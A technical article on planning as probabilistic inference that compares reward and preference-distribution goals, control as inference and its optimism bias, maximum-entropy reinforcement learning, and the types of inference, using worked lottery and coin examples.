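# Planning as probabilistic inference: goals as rewards and goals as preference distributions

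## Goals written as probability distributions

Planning as probabilistic inference is a family of methods in artificial intelligence, control engineering and neuroscience that treат choosing actions as a problem in probability. Just as a doctor can reason from a rash back to the diseases that could have caused it, a planner can use the same rules to reason from a goal back to the actions that would probably achieve it. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, compares planning to sensor processing, where inference produces a probability distribution over states of the world given the sensor readings. In planning, it produces a distribution over actions given the goal.

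Planning as probabilistic inference needs goals in a form that probability theory can use. Economists and engineers mostly write a goal as a *reward*, a number that measures how good a state, action or observation is. A *preference distribution*, usually labelled C, instead gives more probability to the states or observations that the agent should reach. An exponential formula converts rewards into a preference distribution, and a logarithm converts the distribution back into rewards. Planners that start from the same rewards can still act differently, because there is more than one way to act on a distribution.

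### States, actions and policies

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with its environment in a loop. The agent takes an action, the environment changes and returns an observation, and the agent updates its memory before acting again. The *state* of the environment is whatever determines, together with the agent's action, what can happen next. An *observation* is the information about the state that reaches the agent, and it is often noisy or incomplete. For example, a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and a door it sees could be in any of several corridors.

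The simplest formal model, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), avoids this difficulty by letting the agent see the state directly. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a number of time steps, a probability for each starting state, a reward R(s) for each state, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A modeller can still account for earlier events by including the relevant history in the state. Including the last action or the previous state in the same way lets R(s) represent rewards that depend on them.

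A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action given the current state. In a world without chance, the two are nearly equivalent because the agent can foresee every state it will pass through. When chance plays a part, only a policy can respond to how things turned out. However, in active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience associated with Karl Friston at University College London, "policy" means a fixed sequence of actions. This can confuse newcomers, and Da Costa and colleagues include a warning about it with their definitions.

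Under the usual objective, the agent should follow the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which Murphy identifies as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. When the task has no fixed end, a discount factor γ just below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 fifteen steps from now counts for 0.86. The textbook way to find the best policy is *backward induction*, which starts at the last decision and finds the best action in every state the agent might then occupy. It uses those results to do the same for the second-to-last decision, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues trace the method to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1913.

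Backward induction has to visit every state at every step, which is impractical when the state describes many joints of a robot arm or many agents. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) gives this as a reason to recast control as inference. Statisticians already have approximate methods for large probabilistic models, and these methods can also solve planning problems written in the right form.

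In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the state s is hidden, and the agent sees only observations o, which occur with probability P(o | s). The agent must maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states, and update it with each observation. It can choose the best action from this belief alone, without any other record of the past. Computing the belief and the best policy exactly is, in general, "wildly intractable", in Murphy's words.

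### One safe option and one lottery

For example, an agent might face a single choice between a safe action and a lottery. The safe action always leads to a state with reward 1. The lottery has a 0.2 probability of leading to a winning state with reward 4, and otherwise leads to a losing state with reward 0.

Before it acts, the agent can assign each action a *predictive distribution*, Q, which gives the probability of each outcome. With outcomes ordered as safe state, win, loss, the safe action has Q = (1, 0, 0) and the lottery has Q = (0, 0.2, 0.8). The expected reward is 1 for the safe action and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8 for the lottery, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe action. Because the agent decides only once, there is no difference here between a plan and a policy.

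### Conditioning, entropy and divergence

*Conditioning* is the basic operation of Bayesian inference. If P(x, y) is the joint probability of x and y, then the probability of x once y is known is

P(x | y) = P(x, y) / P(y).

Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in any of four corridors. Two of them always show a door to the camera, and the other two do so half the time. The probability of seeing a door is therefore 0.75. After the robot sees one, the first two corridors each have probability 1/3 and the other two each have probability 1/6. In planning, x is typically a sequence of future states and actions, and y is reaching the goal.

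*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is:

H[Q] = −Σ Q(s) log Q(s).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a certain outcome has none. *Cross-entropy* takes its average over one distribution and its logarithm from another:

H[Q, C] = −Σ Q(s) log C(s).

The quantity −log C(s) is known as the surprise of s under C, a technical term that implies nothing about feelings. Cross-entropy is thus the average surprise, measured by C, of outcomes that in fact follow Q. Subtracting the entropy of Q leaves the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

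KL(Q || C) = H[Q, C] − H[Q] = Σ Q(s) log (Q(s) / C(s)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. It is 0.51 nats from the fair coin to the biased one and 0.37 nats in the other direction. When Q comes first, the divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under C. It does not become infinite just because C gives some probability to outcomes that Q never produces.

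Exact conditioning is often impractical because P(y) is a sum over every possible x, and x may be a whole trajectory. With ten states and twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ trajectories. If the model is a simple chain in time, *message passing* avoids listing them all by sending local summaries from one time step to the next. In models with many interacting parts, even message passing can require too much computation.

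*Variational inference* replaces the sum with an optimisation. One picks a manageable family of distributions and looks for the member Q closest to the true posterior P(x | y), in the sense of the smallest KL divergence. Since the posterior is the very thing one cannot compute, the algorithm works with the *variational free energy*, which needs only the joint probability:

F[Q] = Σ Q(x) [log Q(x) − log P(x, y)] = KL(Q || P(x | y)) − log P(y).

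The last term does not depend on Q, so lowering F lowers the divergence by the same amount. Machine learning researchers usually flip the sign and maximise the result, which they call an evidence lower bound. In planning, every variable lies in the future, so none has been observed yet. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) therefore write the free energy of a planning problem as the KL divergence from the agent's beliefs about the future to a model of the environment multiplied by preference factors.

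### From reward to preference and back

Those preference factors come from the *Boltzmann distribution*, which physicists use for the states of a system at a given temperature:

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(s′)) over all states s′.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β, always positive, is the *inverse temperature*. In the physical analogy, reward plays the part of negative energy. Taking logarithms gives log C(s) = βR(s) − log Z, and rearranging gives the way back:

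R(s) = (1/β) log C(s) + constant,

with (1/β) log Z as the constant.

For the lottery at β = 1, the weights exp(R) are 2.72 for the safe state, 54.6 for the win and 1 for the loss. Dividing each weight by their sum, 58.3, gives C. Other values of β give quite different distributions from the same three rewards.

| Outcome | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | C at β = 0.1 | C at β = 1 | C at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
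| Safe state | 1 | 2.72 | 0.307 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Win | 4 | 54.6 | 0.415 | 0.936 | 0.997 |
| Loss | 0 | 1 | 0.278 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |

This calculation does not use the lottery's odds. At β = 1, C gives the win a probability of 0.936, although no action produces it with probability above 0.2. C describes what the agent should prefer, and Q contains the facts about what the agent can bring about.

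The translation keeps the order of the states and the differences between their rewards. For any two states, C(s) / C(s′) = exp(β(R(s) − R(s′))), so only differences matter. Adding 100 to every reward multiplies each weight by the same factor, which Z cancels. Levine (2018) uses this freedom in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. He treats exp(reward) as the probability of an artificial binary "optimality variable", which only makes sense if no reward exceeds zero, and he notes that subtracting the maximum reward from all of them ensures this without loss of generality. However, when tasks can end at different times, a constant added at every step changes the total reward of long trajectories more than that of short ones, so it cancels only if all the trajectories being compared have the same length.

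Multiplying the three rewards by ten, from 1, 4 and 0 to 10, 40 and 0, does not change the choices of an agent that maximises expected reward, but it does change the Boltzmann distribution. With the larger numbers and β still at 1, the probability of the win falls short of certainty by about one part in ten trillion. Someone therefore has to decide how much a unit of reward is worth by choosing β, since each unit of difference in reward multiplies the odds by exp(β). Levine points out that one can always absorb β into the reward and leave it out of the formulas, as Nuijten and colleagues do when they write preferences as proportional to exp(R). The scale of the rewards then has the same effect as β. As β falls towards zero, C approaches a uniform distribution and the agent has almost no preferences. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the states with the highest reward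 and divides equally among them.

A designer can also start with probabilities and derive the rewards they imply. Preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three states correspond to reward gaps of 1.25 and 0.69 between successive states at β = 1, and to gaps half that size at β = 2. A probability of exactly zero corresponds to a reward of minus infinity, so the goal "be in this set of states, and nowhere else" is a limiting case. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* argues that a goal distribution is a better representation than a fixed set of goal states for many robotics applications, because noisy sensors and learned models leave the robot uncertain about what counts as the goal.

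Over several time steps, rewards add. Exponentials turn sums into products, so the preference for a whole trajectory s₁, …, sₙ is

C(s₁, …, sₙ) = exp(β[R(s₁) + … + R(sₙ)]) / Zⁿ = C(s₁) × C(s₂) × … × C(sₙ).

Da Costa and colleagues use this form to extend preferences over states to preferences over paths. It is convenient because an algorithm can score each time step separately. But C then treats the steps as independent, so the preferred state at step two is the same whatever happened at step one. A goal whose parts must happen in order, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, requires a state that records whether the agent has the key. Because the normalising sum runs over every conceivable sequence, C also assigns probability to trajectories that no sequence of actions could produce. In two rounds of the lottery at β = 1, C assigns probability 0.88 to two wins, but an agent that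 plays both rounds wins both with probability 0.04.

### Expected reward and the extra entropy term

An agent that has both C and a predictive distribution Q for each action still needs a way to score one against the other. Cross-entropy is one candidate. Substituting log C(s) = βR(s) − log Z into its definition gives

H[Q, C] = −β E_Q[R] + log Z,

where E_Q[R] is the expected reward under Q. Neither β nor Z depends on what the agent does. The action with the lowest cross-entropy is therefore the action with the highest expected reward, for every positive β. In the lottery at β = 1, log Z is 4.07, so the safe action scores 3.07 and the lottery 3.27. The gap of 0.2 is exactly the gap in expected reward. Nuijten and colleagues give the name cross-entropy planning to this objective when the agent also commits to a policy. An agent that uses C in this way behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser,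 and the move to probabilities has changed only the notation.

The KL divergence is the other natural candidate, since it measures how far the predicted future lies from the preferred one. By its definition it equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of Q:

KL(Q || C) = −β E_Q[R] − H[Q] + log Z.

Minimising this means maximising E_Q[R] + (1/β) H[Q]. The agent now gains from an uncertain future as well as from high reward, with one nat of entropy worth 1/β units of reward. The value of β can therefore change the agent's choice, which it could not do under cross-entropy.

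An agent with complete control over outcomes could choose any Q. If it minimises cross-entropy, it puts all its probability on the best state, because giving any to a worse state lowers the average reward. If it minimises the KL divergence, it chooses Q = C, so in the lottery's three states it would deliberately spend about 5 per cent of its time in the safe state and 2 per cent in the losing one. The first agent uses C to measure how much better one state is than another, while the second tries to reproduce C, including its small probabilities. Real agents can choose only among the distributions that their actions make available, and minimising the KL divergence selects the one closest to C.

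At very large β the disagreement nearly vanishes. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a plan that minimises the KL divergence also maximises expected reward. Entropy then matters only for breaking ties between equally rewarding plans, where the agent takes the one whose future states are most varied. They describe this as leaving options open. That description fits when the variety comes from choices the agent has yet to make, but it fits less well when the variety comes from chance events the agent does not control, because both contribute to the entropy of future states in the same way.

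The entropy term measures different things depending on what Q covers, even though the formula looks the same. In Levine's derivation, Q is a distribution over trajectories of states and actions in a deterministic world. The remaining term is the entropy of the agent's action choices, so the agent gains from acting unpredictably. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, Q is a distribution over future states under a fixed plan, so the agent gains from unpredictable results.

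### Where the idea came from

*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) describes an early version of the method. It treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, conditions the model on reaching a goal state within a set number of steps, and computes the posterior distribution over actions. In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) objected that the number of steps was arbitrary and that the most probable action sequence need not maximise expected reward. They instead used a mixture of processes of different lengths, each with a single reward at its end, and gave longer processes less weight. In that mixture, the probability of receiving the reward equals the discounted expected return times a constant, so a standard algorithm for maximising likelihoods finds the best policy. On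 a maze of 100 by 100 cells, in which a fifth of all moves went astray at random, it found the same policy as the classical methods wherever the agent was at all likely to go. Toussaint and Storkey rescaled reward linearly to lie between 0 and 1 and treated the result as a probability, so their method has no exponential and no β to choose. Inference therefore does not require the Boltzmann form, which is a convention, though adopting it has consequences.

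The exponential came from control theory. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, also from 2006, Todorov let the agent alter transition probabilities directly and penalized it by the KL divergence between the altered dynamics and the original ones. An exponential change of variable then turned the normally nonlinear central equation of optimal control into a linear one. Kappen and colleagues later wrote the entire control cost as one KL divergence, which is minimized by a Boltzmann distribution over trajectories, and recovered Kappen's 2005 method for continuous systems as a special case.

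Friston's group came to the subject from neuroscience. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, specified good behaviour by a probability distribution of desired states and had a simulated agent solve the mountain-car problem, a standard benchmark, by minimising free energy. They concluded that there was no need to invoke reward, value or utility. A few years later, *What is value* extended the argument to Markov decision processes and showed how prior beliefs can replace cost functions. The inverse Boltzmann formula somewhat weakens the 2009 conclusion, since any distribution of desired states fixes a reward function once someone has chosen β, up to a constant that makes no difference. The two schools can differ in substance over the entropy term and over how the agent handles states it cannot see.

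## Conditioning on success: control as inference

The usual reference for planning as inference in machine learning is Levine's 2018 tutorial on *control as inference*. The planner uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent probably took, given invented evidence that every future step went well. This gives sensible plans in a world without chance, but otherwise it can lead an agent to gamble, as in the lottery example. Levine corrects this by restricting what the inference may conclude.

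### Optimality variables

For each time step t, Levine adds an *optimality variable* Oₜ, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 if it was not. Its probability depends on the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s:

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

The formula assumes β = 1. For any other value, βr replaces r throughout. Nobody observes Oₜ. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the exponential as a modelling assumption, chosen because it makes the answer match a form of reinforcement learning already in use.

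Suppose that all actions have equal prior probability, and condition on every Oₜ being 1. The posterior probability of a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, is then

P(τ | all Oₜ = 1) ∝ [P(s₁) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] × exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)).

The part in square brackets is the dynamics, the probability that the environment produces these states given these actions. The other part is the exponential of the total reward. The posterior gives zero probability to sequences that no agent could bring about, unlike the preference distribution C, which contains only the exponential.

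Levine's shift keeps every reward at or below zero. In the lottery, the rewards become −3 for the safe state, 0 for a win and −4 for a loss. The posterior stays the same because normalising removes the common factor. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) calls the unshifted exponential harmless for the inference, although its own model replaces it with a logistic sigmoid, which always lies between 0 and 1. One can also drop the optimality variables and multiply each trajectory's probability by exp(r) directly. Levine shows that the calculations are the same, but he keeps the variables because they make the derivation easier to follow.

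### Backward messages and soft values

Message passing finds the policy without listing trajectories. Let mₜ(s, a) be the probability that every step from t to the end is optimal, if the agent is in state s at time t and takes action a. (Levine's symbol for this is β, which would clash with the inverse temperature.) The calculation runs backwards from the last step, T:

1. At the last step, m_T(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)).
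2. The message for a state is the average over its actions: mₜ(s) = (1/|A|) Σ mₜ(s, a), where |A| is the number of actions.
3. One step earlier, mₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) mₜ₊₁(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.
4. By Bayes' rule, the policy at each step is π(a | s) = mₜ(s, a) / Σ mₜ(s, a′), with the sum running over all actions a′.

Taking logarithms turns these products into something close to backward induction. Define V(s, a) = log m(s, a), and

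V(s) = log Σ exp(V(s, a)),

which leaves out a constant that is the same for every state if all states offer the same number of actions. Levine calls these *soft value functions*, and much of the literature writes Q for V(s, a). The policy becomes π(a | s) = exp(V(s, a) − V(s)).

The word "soft" refers to the way V(s) combines the values of the actions, where backward induction would take their maximum. If two actions are worth 5 and 1, the formula gives 5.02, close to the maximum. If they are worth 0.5 and 0.1, it gives 1.01, well above either. Rawat points out that economists already had the same formula, as the social surplus function in Daniel McFadden's theory of how people choose among discrete options.

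What remains is the link between one time step and the next. With deterministic dynamics, each action has a single possible next state s′, and step 3 becomes

V(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′).

This is the ordinary *Bellman equation*, the recursion behind backward induction. The most probable trajectory is then the one with the highest total reward. With stochastic dynamics, step 3 instead becomes

V(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)],

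where the Bellman equation would have the plain average E[V(s′)]. An exponential grows so fast that one excellent outcome can dominate the average, even if it is unlikely.

### Why the posterior prefers the lottery

With equal priors on the two actions, the lottery problem has three possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Prior probability | Probability that O = 1 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
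| Safe action | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.188 |
| Lottery, win | 0.1 | 1 | 0.756 |
| Lottery, loss | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.055 |

The last two rows add up to a posterior probability of about 0.81 for the lottery, even though the safe action has the higher expected reward (1 against 0.8). The posterior also raises the probability of winning, given that the agent picked the lottery, from its true value of 0.2 to 0.756 / 0.812, or about 0.93.

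This error is called *optimistic inference*. The agent controls its actions but not the lottery draw, yet Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of both to fit the assumed success. Someone who hears that a ticket holder has just become rich should conclude that the ticket probably won, but that is no reason to buy a ticket. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) similarly notes that conditioning on the goal favours trajectories in which chance events happen to bring it about.

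Levine explains that the posterior treats the agent as able to change the dynamics, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the changed probabilities to the true ones. In the lottery, moving the chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.93 incurs a penalty of 1.27 nats and raises the expected reward from 0.8 to 3.73. Subtracting the penalty from the new expected reward gives 2.46, which equals log E[exp R] for the lottery, compared with 1 for the safe action.

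The error is dangerous because the penalty for ruling out a loss altogether is only log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, however bad the loss would be. If losing gave a reward of −1000 instead of 0, the expected reward of the lottery would drop to about −799, but its posterior probability would only fall from 0.81 to 0.80.

Optimistic inference does not always reverse the order of the actions. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) considers two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0, with different chances of giving 1. Control as inference averages exp(reward), while maximum-entropy methods exponentiate the average reward, so they assign different probabilities to the actions. But because both actions have the same two possible rewards, both methods favor the one more likely to give 1. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, the better action gets a probability of 0.685 under control as inference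 and 0.690 under maximum-entropy methods. The posterior wrongly favors the lottery because the lottery's best reward is much larger than any the safe action offers.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair uses variational inference with a family of distributions that all keep the true dynamics:

Q(τ) = P(s₁) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Only the policy π is left to vary, and Q is the predictive distribution for an agent that follows π. This is *structured* variational inference because the variational family is restricted to distributions of this form.

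In the variational free energy, log Q(τ) and log P(τ, all Oₜ = 1) contain the same terms log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), so these cancel. Apart from a constant that comes from the equal action priors, minimising what is left means maximising

Σ E_Q[r(sₜ, aₜ) + H[π(· | sₜ)]],

where H[π(· | sₜ)] is the entropy of the agent's choice in state sₜ. This is the objective of *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*: collect as much reward as possible while acting as unpredictably as possible. In a deterministic world the exact posterior already optimises it. In a stochastic world, only the restricted version does.

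One can solve the new problem backwards as well. At the last step the best policy is proportional to exp(r), as before. At earlier steps, the value of an action becomes

V(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

so the ordinary average replaces log E[exp V(s′)]. The soft maximum over actions stays. In the lottery, the safe action is now worth 1 and the lottery 0.8, and the probability of choosing the lottery is exp(0.8) / (exp(0.8) + exp(1)), or about 0.45. An agent that does choose it expects to win with probability 0.2. If a loss paid −1000, the agent would practically never play.

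Raising β shows how different the two methods are.

| β | Exact posterior: probability of lottery | Exact posterior: probability of winning it | Fixed dynamics: probability of lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.40 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.12 |

When β is small, both agents choose almost at random. As β grows, the repaired agent's choice converges to the safe action, which maximises expected reward, while the agent that uses the exact posterior becomes certain to gamble. If a designer saw the second agent gambling and raised β to give reward more weight, the agent would gamble more often.

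The repair does not change the target of the inference. At β = 1, the best distribution in the restricted family is still 1.07 nats from the exact posterior, because no policy can make winning as likely as it is under the posterior. Levine at first calls the fixed-dynamics solution "perhaps a bit unsatisfying", since it departs from plain inference in a graphical model, but then shows that it is a standard form of approximate inference. The approximation is better than the exact answer here because its restriction specifies which variables the agent controls, which the original model does not.

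Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason not to use the exact posterior as a policy. The posterior cannot be computed when actions are continuous, like the torques in a robot's joints. Restricting the policy to a convenient family, such as Gaussian distributions, solves this in the same step that holds the dynamics fixed. The agent does not need to know the dynamics, since it can sample from them by acting and observing what happens.

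### What action entropy costs

The repaired agent uses the correct odds but still plays the lottery 45 per cent of the time, because the objective rewards unpredictable choices, not because the agent is optimistic. A nearly even split between two actions has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which outweighs the drop in expected reward from 1 to 0.91. The uncertainty of the draw adds nothing to the objective, because the dynamics cancelled out of it.

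Action entropy depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the agent has two identical buttons for the safe option instead of one, and still has one for the lottery. Each safe button has a weight of exp(1), so the probability of choosing the lottery falls from 0.45 to 0.29, though the outcomes are the same. A prior that split one share between the two safe buttons would undo the effect.

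Over several steps, the agent also seeks out states where it can act unpredictably. Tolpin gives an example with one state and two actions. The first action gives no reward and leads back to the same state with probability ρ, and otherwise ends the episode. The second gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. By his equation, with ρ = 0.9 and β = 1, the maximum-entropy agent takes the second action on only 22 per cent of its visits to the state, because every return is another chance to gain entropy. It still collects the reward in about 74 per cent of episodes, since it usually gets to choose again.

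Tolpin proposes to infer the policy itself instead. He gives each deterministic policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, draws one and follows it. In his example, this method picks the paying action with probability 0.73, whatever the value of ρ. In a single choice like the lottery, it gives the same probability, 0.45, as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but Tolpin interprets the randomness as uncertainty about which policy is preferred, so a small difference in return expresses a weak preference.

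Random actions can be useful in practice. Levine describes a four-legged robot whose reward depended only on its speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach it to run in some arbitrary direction, while the best maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions equally often. That policy is a good starting point for later training on a more specific task. Levine also reports that robots trained this way cope well with unexpected disturbances, although he notes that the theory behind this was undeveloped. But Rawat points out that at any finite β, the policy is suboptimal for the original rewards and gives some probability even to catastrophic actions. A high enough β can make that probability negligible, but not zero.

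### Toussaint and Storkey's alternative

Toussaint and Storkey had avoided both the optimism and the leftover randomness in 2006. With their linearly rescaled rewards as the probabilities of a yes/no reward event, they treat the policy as a set of unknown parameters and look for the values that make this event most likely. The tool for this is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard statistical algorithm for fitting a model with hidden variables. It alternates between two steps:

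- The E-step takes the current policy as given and computes the posterior over states, actions and the length of the episode, on the assumption that the reward event happened.
- The M-step updates the policy. In the ordinary version, the new probability of each action is its posterior probability from the E-step.

In the lottery, dividing the rewards by 4 gives reward probabilities of 0.25 for the safe state, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the lottery as a whole has a reward probability of 0.2. Starting from an even split, the first round lowers the probability of choosing the lottery to 0.2 / 0.45, or about 0.44. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the lottery by 0.8, so the probability is about 0.10 after ten rounds and 0.01 after twenty. Toussaint and Storkey used a greedier M-step that moves straight to the action with the highest reward probability, so their method would choose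 the safe action after one round.

The E-step is, if anything, more optimistic than Levine's posterior. Given that the agent played the lottery and the reward event happened, it must have won, so the posterior probability of a win is 1. This does no harm because the M-step keeps only the action probabilities, and the next round uses the true odds of winning again. The linear scale prevents gambling by making the probability of success proportional to expected reward. EM alone would not prevent it, because with exp(r) as the probability of success, the first round would put the probability of playing the lottery at 0.81, as before, and the second at 0.95.

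With exact inference and the greedy M-step, the method is effectively the same as policy iteration, a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Toussaint and Storkey thought the advantage of their version was that it could use approximate inference where exact calculation is impossible. In one test, an agent had to reach a target on a continuous plane, and stronger actions brought more noise. The agent learned to take a strong first action towards the target and then small, precise ones, much as a golfer does.

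### The framework in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly use control as inference in its repaired form. Rawat describes it as a mathematical language for showing how algorithms are related and calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference". Estimating the soft values with neural networks gives soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, two standard methods for training agents. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) derives the maximum-entropy objective from structured variational inference instead of assuming it. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) uses the same objective to learn compact representations of what an agent observes.

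Other work combines the exponential with EM. In *FLAG* (2026), a method for training policies built from flow models, the E-step multiplies the current policy by an exponential of each action's estimated value, and the M-step fits a new policy to the result. *Follow the Winners* (2026), which is about fine-tuning models with reinforcement learning, values the framework because it naturally regularises approximate policy improvement, keeping each update cautious. A known weakness of the framework is that it fails to explore. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, attribute this to its neglect of uncertainty about the environment.

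Plain conditioning on success is also widely used, often under other names. Developers of language models collect a model's answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this practice and gives DeepSeek-R1 as one example. Exact success conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of leading to success, as Toussaint and Storkey's ordinary M-step also does. Russo proves that exact conditioning cannot lower the success rate, but it can raise it very little. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the model starts by choosing them equally often, one round closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy.

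Language models avoid one source of optimism because writing text is deterministic. Each token (a word or piece of a word) the model chooses is added to the text so far, so a successful answer cannot depend on lucky transitions. This protection is presumably weaker when a model acts through websites or people, whose responses it does not control.

Whether conditioning is safe also depends on how success is defined. Russo shows that it remains safe if each trajectory counts as a success with probability equal to its rescaled reward, which is how Toussaint and Storkey treat rewards. Many developers instead count every result above some threshold as a success. With a threshold of 3 in the lottery, only winning tickets would count, so a model trained on the successes would always play. Decision Transformers, which generate actions conditional on a desired total reward, can fail in the same way.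 Rawat cites a 2022 experiment by Paster and colleagues in which such a model, conditioned on high returns, chose gambles over a safe action that was better, and more data would not have corrected it.

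## Which kind of inference is planning: a comparison on stochastic problems

Control as inference finds the probability of each action by summing over everything else that might happen. This is one of several standard types of inference on a probabilistic model, and researchers have called most of them "planning as inference". In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) expressed these types in one mathematical form. They showed that none of them reliably finds the best policy when the environment is random, and they defined another type that does.

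### One objective with different entropy terms

Their model gives each sequence of states and actions a weight,

w = P(s₁) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(λ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)).

This is the unnormalised posterior from control as inference, with λ in place of β. A separate letter is useful because β controlled both how the agent treats gambles and how randomly it acts, while λ here controls only how it treats gambles.

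The types of inference differ in where they add up weights and where they look for the largest:

- *Marginal inference* adds up the weights of all sequences. Levine's exact posterior comes from sums of this kind.
- *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) inference finds the single sequence of states and actions with the largest weight.
- *Marginal MAP* inference adds up the weights over states and finds the fixed plan with the largest total.
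- *Planning inference* finds the policy with the largest expected value of exp(λ × total reward).

Taking the logarithm of each result and dividing by λ turns it into an amount of reward. One can also get the same number by choosing a distribution Q over sequences to maximise

(1/λ) × (E_Q[log w] + entropy term).

The first part, E_Q[log w], is the negative of what physicists call energy. It is the same for every type, so only the entropy term differs. In the table below, H[x | y] is the average uncertainty about x that remains once y is known, and |A| is the number of actions.

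| Type of inference | Entropy term | In words | Tractable if one can list the states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | H[s₁] + Σ H[sₜ₊₁, aₜ \| sₜ] | Uncertainty of states and actions | Yes |
| Marginal, equal action priors | The same, minus log \|A\| per step | The same, less the most that actions could contribute | Yes |
| MAP | 0 | None | Yes |
| Marginal MAP | H[s₁] + Σ (H[sₜ₊₁, aₜ \| sₜ] − H[aₜ]) | Uncertainty of states and actions, less that of each action taken alone | No |
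| Planning | H[s₁] + Σ H[sₜ₊₁ \| sₜ, aₜ] | Uncertainty of states once the actions are known | Yes |

Marginal inference adds H[aₜ | sₜ] to the planning term, which rewards unpredictable actions as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) presents planning as ordinary variational inference with a correction that cancels this reward. Nuijten and colleagues later added information-seeking terms to the same scheme.

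Marginal MAP's term is the planning term minus the *mutual information* between state and action, which measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. This is zero when the agent acts the same way in every state, so marginal MAP penalises policies whose actions depend on the state.

In slides for the paper, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues sort earlier work roughly by type of inference. They put Attias under MAP and Levine under both MAP and marginal inference. They class Toussaint and Storkey's method as learning, because expectation-maximisation changes the model's parameters. The method is exact but does not correspond to any of the standard types.

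### Why a fixed plan loses to a policy

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side correctly. An agent following a policy can say "heads" when it sees heads and "tails" when it sees tails, so it always earns 1. An agent following a fixed plan has to choose one word before the toss, so it earns 0.5 on average.

At λ = 1, the types of inference give the coin game and the earlier lottery these values:

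| Type of inference | Coin game | Lottery or safe action |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.31 | 2.39 |
| Marginal, equal action priors | 0.62 | 1.98 |
| Marginal MAP | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| Planning | 1 | 2.46 |
| Marginal | 1.31 | 2.67 |

In the coin game, marginal MAP gives a plan such as "always say heads" a value of 0.62 instead of 0.5 because it averages exp(reward) before taking the logarithm. MAP counts only one sequence, such as the coin landing heads and the agent then saying "heads", and subtracts 0.69 because the coin had only an even chance of landing heads. Marginal inference overshoots because it also adds up the sequences in which the agent answers wrongly.

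Marginal MAP can represent the policy that names the coin correctly, but scores it lower than the policy of always saying heads. The action reveals the coin exactly, so the mutual information between them is 0.69 nats, which reduces the policy's score from 1 to 0.31.

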